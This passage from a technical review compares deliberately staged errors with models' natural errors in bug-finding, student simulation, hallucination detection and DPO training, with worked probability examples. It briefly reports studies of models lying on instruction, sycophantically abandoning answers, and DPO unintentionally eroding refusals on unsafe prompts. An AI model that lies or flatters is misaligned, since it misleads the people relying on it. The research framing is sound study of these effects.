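Random insertion by a program is a crude form of staging. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI instead had contractors edit ChatGPT's code to add subtle bugs. The contractors checked that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three tries, though this rule wasn't strictly enforced. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than ChatGPT's own bugs that a human rater had already caught.

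McAleese and colleagues call the distributions of natural and inserted bugs "quite different", but part of the gap comes from how they chose the bugs. The natural set contains only bugs that a person had noticed, while the inserted set is weighted towards bugs that a critic had missed. Natural bugs that nobody noticed could be just as hard to find as the inserted ones. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces, but the classifiers weren't trained to distinguish inserted bugs from natural ones.

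The mismatch affected CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained mostly on inserted bugs. It learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

### The same model, with and without an instruction to err

In all three studies, the staged and real errors came from different sources. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to produce both kinds. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug into a working codebase. In the other, they told it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed.

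A language model sorted the bugs by type. Most of the instructed bugs involved either inconsistent stored state or data that two parts of a program share by mistake. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like the bugs in two collections based on human-written code. The instruction probably explains much of this difference, because nearly all the bugs it suggests involve shared data, global state or unexpected changes to objects. For any method that names the errors it wants, as SeaPO does, the type counts will partly reflect the wording of the request.

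On other measures, the instructed bugs were closer to the human ones:

| | SWE-bench Verified (real bugs) | R2E-Gym (reversed human edits) | Instructed bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, average | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines changed, average | 5.6 | 36.0 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The accidental bugs are so large partly because each includes the code for a new feature. Some may not be purely accidental, since Sonwane and colleagues describe asking the model to keep changing the code until a test failed. Still, a developer would choose the accidental bugs based on type alone, but the instructed ones based on size alone.

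Natural errors can also occur together. *OptArgus* (2026), which covers mistakes in turning word problems into optimisation models, uses both inserted and natural errors. Each inserted example has one controlled error, whereas a single natural output may contain several, some caused by others. Prompts for staging errors often rule this out by specifying exactly one error.

### Wording that gives the error away

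*Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found that some bugs written by GPT-4 in an existing test set were labeled as bugs in the code itself, for example by a variable called "unclosedString" with the value "bug introduction". A classifier could detect these bugs without analyzing what the program does.

Subtler cues can have the same effect in prose. In *PARALLAX*, a study of hallucination-detection tests, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a baseline that only measures how many distinctive words an answer shares with the reference answer. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers on purpose, but about 0.5 on two sets of answers that models had generated freely (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging, because the baseline needs the reference answer and HaluEval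 puts the correct and false answers in the same prompt. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue more generally in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the test set.

*Lost in Speech* (2026) tested whether detectors of false news were responding to style or to truth. In its staged data, humans wrote the true articles and a language model wrote the false ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising machine-written prose. The researchers rewrote true articles in a different style without changing any facts. The detector ReMBERT flagged 35% of the original true articles as false, but all of the rewritten ones. Another detector, mDeBERTa, flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of the false ones, so it was partly responding to the content.

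Despite this, ReMBERT did slightly better on real-world articles than on staged ones. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.82 versus 0.79 in Russian and 0.88 versus 0.86 in Kazakh. A detector can therefore rely heavily on a cue specific to the staged data and still appear to transfer well.

### Do models told to imitate students make students' mistakes?

Education researchers have large records of real mistakes to compare with staged ones. Their studies test whether a model can reproduce people's errors, which may be harder than reproducing its own.

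MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Students*, asked GPT-4 to put bugs into five Java programs and compared the bugs with 18 types of student mistake from a study of 37 million compilations. Each of their three prompts produced 125 programs.

| Prompt | Bugs outside the 18 student types |
|---|---|
| No information about student bugs | 68.8% |
| List of the 18 types | 6.4% |
| List with each type's frequency | 9.6% |

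The 68.8% overstates how unrealistic the unguided bugs were. More than half of those bugs were logic errors or loops that started or stopped one step off. The list of 18 didn't include these mistakes, but students make them, and the paper's second experiment uses a record of off-by-one errors by 900 students.

Only the prompt that included error frequencies led GPT-4 to produce a distribution of errors that didn't differ significantly from the students' (p = 0.91). That p-value seems to come from comparing three broad groups (syntax, type and other errors) rather than 18 separate types, and the individual types match less closely. Mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of student errors but 17.6% of GPT-4's, while stray semicolons after statements such as "if" made up 2.1% of student errors and 8.0% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also often added a comment that pointed out the bug.

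Two years later, individual staged errors had become convincing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) mixed 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 by students, and two of the researchers judged them without knowing the source. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for student work. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for real student programs, so it's unclear how well the judges could tell the two apart. On a five-point scale of plausibility, the model's errors scored 4.27 and the students' scored 3.78.

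The two sets of errors still differed overall. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the model's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Errors that fit no single category, including programs with several faults, made up 7.1% of the model's and 28.3% of the students'. The prompt asked for exactly one logical error per program, which partly explains why the model's errors fit a single category more often.

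Keramati and colleagues also measured how many edits separated each simulated program from the most similar one among about 74,000 student programs. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16 edits, while GPT-5 averaged at least 81 with every prompt, so a more recent model isn't necessarily better at imitating student programs. This measurement can show that every simulated error is close to some real one, but not that the simulated errors cover the range of real ones, so a model that repeated a single common student mistake would score very well.

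Uninstructed errors overlap with students' mistakes too. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that models got wrong without being told to. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, and the largest (72 billion) picked it 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would give 33%.

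### When the model knows the right answer

An instructed error can match a real one word for word and still have a different cause. A video model that confuses the cleaning and the coating has probably failed to work out the order of events. A model that sees every frame and is instructed to call the events simultaneous makes the mistake because it follows the instruction, and it may have worked out the order correctly.

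*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) distinguishes hallucination from lying, which it defines as knowing the true answer and giving a false one because of an instruction or some other incentive. By that definition, an instructed error is a lie only on questions that the model can answer. If the model can't tell what the cook did first, its instructed and natural mistakes may be much the same.

If VideoPASTA's chosen response is correct, the model has answered the question correctly at least once, and the procedure does not require that it ever get the question wrong without being prompted to. A wrong answer sampled under the ordinary prompt would show that the model sometimes fails on that question.

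Role-play experiments offer some indirect evidence that the right answer remains available to a model playing someone who is wrong. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models told to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer because of a misconception. A simulated teacher then addressed that misconception, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. The first kind of feedback should most help a student who really holds the misconception. The models abandoned the wrong answer at high and nearly equal rates in all three cases, as one would expect if they had known the right answer throughout. However, the paper attributes this result to sycophancy, and models could also give up a sincere mistake because a teacher objected.

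### The case for staging

Staged errors can still be made to resemble real ones. A developer can study how a model fails and write the prompt to match, much as MacNeil and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 the list of student errors. Training can go further than prompting. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* fine-tuned a model on human bugs so that the bugs it inserted would look more like human ones. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on wrong answers that follow from specific misconceptions, which brought the models' wrong answers closer to those that experts write for multiple-choice tests. Both approaches must start from a collection of real errors or a good theory of them.

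Some real errors are too rare to collect, which *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives as one reason for inserting hallucinations. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers has to sample about 3,000 answers. If the error is dangerous, instructing a model to make it may be the only practical option.

*HalluPeer* (2026) inserted false claims into peer reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector only on these staged errors. The researchers then checked 1,161 real reviews by hand and found only 20 with genuine errors of this kind. The detector caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only around one warning in 14 was correct.

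The CriticGPT results also support staging errors, even though McAleese and colleagues found differences between inserted and natural bugs. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both kinds of bug. The researchers suspect that the labels were the cause, because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to check it against.

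## What DPO does to a rejected response: theory

A staged error can be a mistake that the model would almost never make under the ordinary prompt. How much this matters depends on how DPO treats improbable rejected responses, which we can partly work out from the loss function, without experiments.

### The loss, its gradient and its optimum

DPO has the same goal as the older methods that use a separate reward model. The policy should give answers that earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues write this goal as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For any one prompt, the policy that does best on it is

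$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

- $y$ is an answer to the prompt.
- $\pi^{*}(y)$ is the probability that the best policy gives this answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives it.
- $r(y)$ is the reward, a number for how good the answer is.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks. A larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.
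- $Z$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7 relative to the others. Two errors with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio they had in the reference model.

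To derive a loss, Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about human choices. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term containing $Z$. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference, which can then be computed from the policy and the reference model alone.

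Let $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and θ stands for its parameters. With $y_w$ as the chosen response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the margin is $m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all pairs. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

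$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with the same weight on both. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.27 at a margin of 10 and 0.007 at a margin of 50.

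The margin measures change since the start of training, so it is zero for every pair at first. DPO therefore starts by giving the same weight to a mistake the model makes a third of the time and one it makes once in a thousand tries. The formula for the best policy also assumes a reward for every possible answer, but a pair compares only two. If the data contain only a correct answer and a staged error, the loss does not directly constrain the model's other mistakes.

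### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model can give only four answers to the question about what the cook does. A is correct and has a probability of 0.50. B and C are errors the model really makes. B swaps the cleaning and the coating (0.30), and C leaves out the cleaning (0.199). D is a staged error, the claim that everything happens at once (0.001).

We can treat the answers as independent options, each with its own score, called a *logit*. The model turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. In this setting, DPO raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others alone. The table shows the result when the chosen and rejected logits each move by 1.

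| Update | A (correct) | B (real error) | C (real error) | D (staged error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.0010 |
| A raised, nothing rejected | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.0005 |
| A raised, D rejected | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.0002 |
| A raised, B rejected | 0.814 | 0.066 | 0.119 | 0.0006 |

With D rejected, for example, A's 0.50 becomes 0.50 × 2.718, or 1.359, and D's 0.001 becomes 0.0004. The four numbers add up to 1.859, and dividing each by that total gives the third row.

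Rejecting D adds almost nothing to what raising A does alone. B and C become rarer only because A takes up more of the total probability, and B is still one and a half times as common as C. Nearly all the useful learning in this case comes from the chosen response, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that chosen responses matter most. Rejecting B instead cuts B to about a fifth of its former rate. It reduces C slightly less than rejecting D does, because some of B's probability moves to C.

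The margin is 2 in both cases, so the loss is the same. A developer who watched only the loss couldn't tell the runs apart, even though one model is wrong 27% of the time and the other 19%.

Larger margins widen the difference. A's probability can at most double, to 1, so its log-probability can rise by at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. To reach a margin of 10, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by at least 9.3, which makes the answer about 11,000 times rarer. This would nearly eliminate B, a common mistake, by reducing it from 30% of answers to about one in 37,000, while no user would notice D falling from one in a thousand to less than one in ten million.

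A single wording of a long answer starts with a much lower log-probability, so it has more room to rise before reaching the ceiling. In practice, the log-probabilities of chosen responses often don't rise much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) splits the margin into two parts, each a scaled change in log-probability. The part from rejected responses was −14.2, while the part from chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. Nearly the whole margin came from lowering the log-probability of rejected responses, even though the method included an extra term to support the chosen ones.

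### When suppression spreads

In a real model, all answers depend on the same parameters instead of each having its own logit, so lowering the probability of one answer can also lower the probability of others that the model represents in a similar way.

This could make the staged error useful. Suppose that B and D both depend on how the model represents the order of events, and that lowering D's logit by 1 also lowers B's by 0.5. Then A ends at 0.781 and B at 0.105, and A gets more than half of the extra benefit it would get from rejecting B directly. But D also shares most of its words with the correct answer. If the 0.5 comes off A's logit instead, A reaches only 0.623, which is worse than with no rejected response. This could explain why action scores were lower after Kulkarni and Fazli trained on timing errors alone.

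Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured this kind of spread by training models with DPO and tracking the probabilities of many responses outside the training data, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses. Rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of chosen ones. So suppression does reach other wordings of the same content, as a developer who instructs a model to make errors needs it to.

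Ren and Sutherland also trained models on one type of response and measured the effect on others, with a less encouraging result. The models treated all of ChatGPT's text as similar, however much the meanings differed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the phrases a model uses often act as a fingerprint. If text that a model writes when instructed to err has such a fingerprint too, suppression could spread mainly to other text in that style and have little effect on real mistakes, which the model makes in its ordinary style.

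### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland describe the *squeezing effect*, which is how probability shifts when training pushes an answer down. A gradient step that lowers one option's logit raises each of the others in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most probable of them gains most. If the rejected option was rare, it has almost no probability to lose, and the most probable option gains at the expense of all the others.

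Whether this does harm depends on which answer is most probable. Suppose the model is usually wrong, with the correct answer A at 0.30, the real error B at 0.50, and C and D as before. One push of size 1 against the staged error D, with no push toward any answer, raises B to 0.56 and lowers A to 0.275, so the model is wrong more often. The same push against B lowers B to 0.32 and raises A to 0.43.

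None of this shows in the earlier table because raising A causes an equal and opposite redistribution that cancels it. Ren and Sutherland point out that the two cancel only when both pushes happen in the same context. For text, that holds only up to the first token where the two answers differ. After that, the model predicts each answer's next token from different preceding words, so nothing cancels the effect of the push against the rejected answer.

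They demonstrated the effect with a simple classifier that chooses among 50 options. When all the options were about equally likely, training against one of them spread its probability evenly over the rest. When a few options dominated, training against the leading one moved its probability to the others in that group. Training against an option with a probability of about one in 100,000 sharply raised the probability of the leading option and lowered all the others, including some that had been fairly likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 options, and language models typically choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

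The language-model test used Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. Almost every tracked response became less probable during DPO, including the chosen ones. The probability shifted to the model's most likely tokens. In one run of eight passes through the data, the combined log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and a model that concentrates probability on them may start to repeat phrases.

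If improbable rejected responses are the problem, making them more probable before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by training a model to imitate both the chosen and rejected responses, then running DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained to imitate only the chosen responses. After four passes of DPO on each model, ChatGPT rated its answers better than the other model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Both runs used the same preference pairs, so this is fairly direct evidence that a rejected response's starting probability matters, although the extra training may have helped in other ways.

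The remedy did less in a later test. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs and recorded these average changes in log-probability:

| Method | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Imitate both responses first, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| DPO with a gate on the rejected response | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

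Training the model to imitate both responses first gave unrelated text a little protection but did not protect the chosen responses. Mouiche and Bahi's own method, the gate, reduces the rejected response's contribution to the loss once the typical probability of its tokens falls below about 0.1. This reversed the fall in the chosen responses' probability and spared most unrelated text, which supports the idea that the damage comes from suppressing responses that are already unlikely. However, Cal-DPO, which limits the growth of the margin however unlikely the rejected response is, did nearly as well, with changes of +1.0 and −3.0.

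With the gate, a rejected response containing staged errors would start with about 8% of its normal influence if its tokens typically had a probability of 0.05. If such responses should have so little influence, there was little reason to generate them.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly finds that, in models that handle images, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", because DPO doesn't reduce its push enough once the model can already distinguish the two responses.

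### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as a rewording of the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

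They showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a response to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

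This can't happen if every answer has an independent logit, because the chosen answer's logit would rise. But in a language model, a token's logit depends on how well the token's fixed vector matches a vector the model computes from the context. In a simplified example, each word's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". The word's logit is that number times a value the model computes from the context. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower that value. Lowering it by 1 takes 1 off the logit of "No" and 1.5 off that of "Never", so the margin grows by 0.5 as intended. But it also adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", which lies further in the same direction from "Never" than "No" does.

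Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the theory that Razin and colleagues develop has the same shape. The more alike the model's representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the more the chosen one tends to fall. For longer answers, they measure similarity with the *CHES score*. They add up the model's internal vectors at every position of the chosen response to get a total $H^{+}$, do the same for the rejected response to get $H^{-}$, and compute

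$$\text{CHES} = H^{+} \cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^{2}$$

The first term is large when the two totals point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of $H^{+}$. A response paired with a copy of itself scores zero, and pairs whose two responses the model represents very differently score far below zero.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two responses didn't predict the fall. So a developer can't judge the risk from how many words an inserted error changes, although changing a single detail probably leaves the model's internal vectors for the two responses close together.

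Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two answers to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train each model on its own answers to prefer refusals. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training against one refusal moved probability away from the other too. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates instead. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models didn't cause the drop.

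This is a reason not to assume that a model's own responses are always the safer choice. Training on them did serious damage here, while training on other models' answers did none. In most of these pairs, though, both responses were refusals, so the rejected one wasn't really an error. A wrong answer about the cook differs in substance from the right one, so that pair may be less prone to displacement.

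### The 3D-properties and a test on mathematics

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these observations. Its three Ds are a *drastic drop* in the rejected response's probability, a *degradation* of training into only suppressing the rejected response, and a *dispersion* of probability to responses that aren't in any preference pair.

They compare how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each response's probability. The rejected response's effect divided by the chosen one's equals the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's. This ratio is 500 for A and D in the example and 1.7 for A and B. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its effect grows without limit and the chosen one's shrinks to zero.

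These ratios overstate the imbalance. A change of 0.0005 is half of D's probability but only a thousandth of A's, so equal changes in probability aren't really comparable. Measured in log-probability, DPO's upward push on the chosen response always equals its downward push on the rejected one. Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that the effects on individual tokens are of similar size, though they argue that the imbalance still matters for whole answers.

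Their first experiment trained a tiny network to choose among ten responses to four prompts. Four responses served as chosen, four as rejected, and two appeared in no pair. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell as the two unseen responses gained probability. To imitate on-policy and off-policy data, the researchers started responses at a probability of 0.12 or 0.02, respectively. Training worked best when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12. However, the network made up to 2,000 passes over its few pairs, while DPO on a real model often makes only one.

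They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For on-policy responses, the larger Baichuan2 model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For off-policy responses, the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model from another family. The table shows the percentage of test answers that got full marks from GPT-4. The training problems come from MATH, and SuperCLUE is a separate test.

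| Chosen | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The second and fourth rows both use Baichuan2's solutions as the chosen responses, so they come closest to isolating the effect of the rejected response. Rejecting Baichuan2's own bad solutions gave better results than rejecting Qwen's in all four columns, and the 13B model trained with Qwen's did worse than before training. However, Qwen's answers are another model's mistakes, and it wasn't instructed to make them. The paper also doesn't describe checking that each of Qwen's answers was wrong, whereas GPT-4 had picked Baichuan2's bad solutions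 as the worst of eight.

Yan and colleagues explain the gap by how far the rejected responses fell. They report log-probabilities per token, and the changes for those two rows were:

| Model | Rejected responses from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 |
| 13B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 |
| 33B | Baichuan2 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| 33B | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 |

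The probability of Qwen's answers did fall much further. For the 33B model, that fall accounted for over 99% of the margin, much as the ceiling in the four-answer example would suggest. But the probability of the chosen responses fell only when both responses came from Baichuan2, and that condition also had the best scores. Displacement of the chosen responses therefore can't explain why Qwen's answers worked less well as rejected responses. The pattern fits Razin and colleagues' theory better, since two solutions by the same model are probably more alike. It also suggests that a small fall in the probability of the chosen responses can be harmless.

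Yan and colleagues tried slowing the suppression with a version of DPO that uses a smaller β for the rejected response. This also did little, raising the 33B model's score on MATH from 29.9% to 30.1%.

### When the reference model prefers the error

So far the theory mostly supports using rejected responses that the model is likely to give. But DPO has a weakness with these responses too, because it measures progress relative to the reference model.

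Suppose that the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and a real error 0.6, and that after some training these become 0.35 and 0.45. The correct answer's log-probability has risen by 0.56 and the error's has fallen by 0.29, so the margin is 0.85, but the error is still more likely than the correct answer. With β at 1, the weight on this pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, and it will be 0.25 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

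*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this *premature satisfaction*. In its example, also with β at 1, the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 3 higher than for the chosen one, and training has cut the gap to 1. DPO's weight is then 0.12. A loss based only on the current gap, without the reference model, would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

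With β at 0.1, the weights in both examples would barely have moved from 0.5. The effect still matters at that setting because the log-probabilities of long answers can differ by much more. If training has reduced a gap from 50 to 20, the weight falls to 0.05.

Reference models often give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues checked three versions of Llama-3-8B as reference models on UltraFeedback, and even the strongest did this in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain some of these cases, since shorter responses tend to have higher probabilities. After ordinary DPO, the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 55.9% of test pairs.

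Their remedy is to treat the reference model as neutral whenever it prefers the rejected response, and to use normal DPO otherwise. This raised the 55.9% to 60.4%. Their full method, which also uses a better reference model and requires larger margins, scored an average of 8.9 points above DPO for two Llama-3 models on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. Without these two additions, the lead was 4.7 points.

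DPO may therefore reduce the weight on a naturally occurring error while the mistake is still common. This can't happen with a staged error that is very unlikely under the reference model, because the correct answer was more probable from the start. Instead, DPO spends effort on a comparison that the model already gets right. A loss with β at 1 that used only current probabilities would start with a weight of 0.002 on the pair of A and D and 0.375 on the pair of A and B, whereas DPO starts both at 0.5.

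DPO's early easing can also be useful, because it limits the harm when a label is wrong and the reference model was right to prefer the "rejected" answer. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method may amplify such labeling mistakes. This matters more for naturally occurring errors, because someone has to find and label them.

### What theory predicts

If a staged error is very rare under the ordinary prompt, the theory predicts that the margin will grow mostly because the rejected response becomes less likely. The model's common mistakes should become rarer only to the extent that the chosen response becomes more likely or the suppression spreads to those mistakes. Longer training should increase the margin and the side effects more than accuracy. A mistake that the model often makes should be a better target, provided that DPO's updates don't weaken too soon.

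The theories give conflicting advice about how to build a pair. Ren and Sutherland's work favours rejected responses that the model finds probable, while Razin and colleagues' favours ones that it represents differently from the chosen response. Two samples from the same model meet the first condition and can fail the second. An instructed error in unusual wording may do the reverse. An error inserted into a correct answer is a mixed case, because most of its tokens are probable but it may be very similar to the chosen response. (Yang and colleagues' argument about off-policy data concerns chosen responses too, so the origin of the rejected one is only part of the matter.)

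Theory can't predict how far suppression spreads in a particular model, or whether it affects real mistakes before it affects correct answers. Suppression may not be the main influence on the model. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* separates DPO's upward push on chosen responses from its downward push on rejected ones, and finds that the upward push does most to move the model towards its final answers on familiar kinds of prompt. The downward push had no clear effect on those prompts. It may help with unfamiliar prompts, but its effect on how often judges preferred the model's answers was ambiguous.

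A direct test would be to collect a model's real mistakes, train the model against staged ones, and check whether the real mistakes became rarer relative to the correct answer and whether their frequencies changed relative to each other. In the four-answer example, the second check is the ratio of B to C. If training against D lowers B much more than C, the suppression has spread to the mistake that D was meant to imitate.

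## Comparisons in image and video description

Image models often describe things that aren't in the picture, and developers have built many preference methods to prevent this. They usually test these methods on the same model, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, which comes in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Some methods train it against inserted errors and others against its own mistakes, so the published scores allow a rough comparison of the two. But the methods also differ in many other ways, so a few experiments that change one part of the procedure at a time provide more useful evidence.

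### Counting objects that aren't there

The most common tests count objects that a description mentions but the image doesn't contain. Object HalBench uses photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of everyday object. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) defines its response-level score as the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and its mention-level score as the percentage of all object mentions that are wrong. If every description names ten objects and one of the ten isn't there, the response-level score is 100 and the mention-level score is 10.

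AMBER has 1,004 images, each with a list of the objects in it. It gives the same kind of response-level score, along with CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. Another score counts only the absent objects that people might expect from the scene, such as a chair beside a table. None of these scores covers other kinds of mistake, so a description whose only mistake is putting a real bicycle on the wrong side of the scene counts as free of hallucinations.

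A model can also improve its hallucination scores by writing less, because hallucinations cluster late in a description. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the first sentence of LLaVA's descriptions lowered the response-level hallucination score on Object HalBench from 51.0 to 49.8, while deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0. AMBER's coverage score can reveal whether a model improved by writing less, but not every paper reports it.

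### The argument against inserted errors

In their work on hallucination, Yang and colleagues classify POVID and HALVA as methods that insert errors. In POVID, GPT-4V adds plausible false details to a reference answer, and the unaltered answer is the chosen response. HALVA replaces phrases in a correct description with hallucinated ones and trains the model with a phrase-level loss. Yang and colleagues expect the model to gain little from either method because the hallucinations aren't its own. Training makes the correct answer more likely, but it doesn't directly make the model's real hallucinations less likely, since nobody has identified them. In the four-answer example, training would reject the inserted error D but not the real errors B and C.

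The argument is reasonable, but the paper's mathematics is about chosen responses. Each answer contributes $P \log (P/Q)$ to the KL penalty in DPO's objective, where $P$ is the policy's probability for the answer and $Q$ is the reference model's. If $Q$ is close to zero and $P$ isn't, the contribution is very large. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model cannot learn a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write.

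"Never" is too strong unless $Q$ is exactly zero. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy makes a one-in-a-million answer as likely as all the others combined once its reward is about 1.4 higher than theirs. The penalty also doesn't make it harder to suppress an improbable rejected response, because that response's contribution to the penalty stays close to zero as $P$ falls.

Another step in the argument applies better to rejected responses. When training raises the log-probability of a very unlikely chosen response, the margin grows quickly and DPO's weight on the pair shrinks, long before the model would write that response. An unlikely rejected response could shrink the weight in the same way, though Yang and colleagues don't propose or test this.

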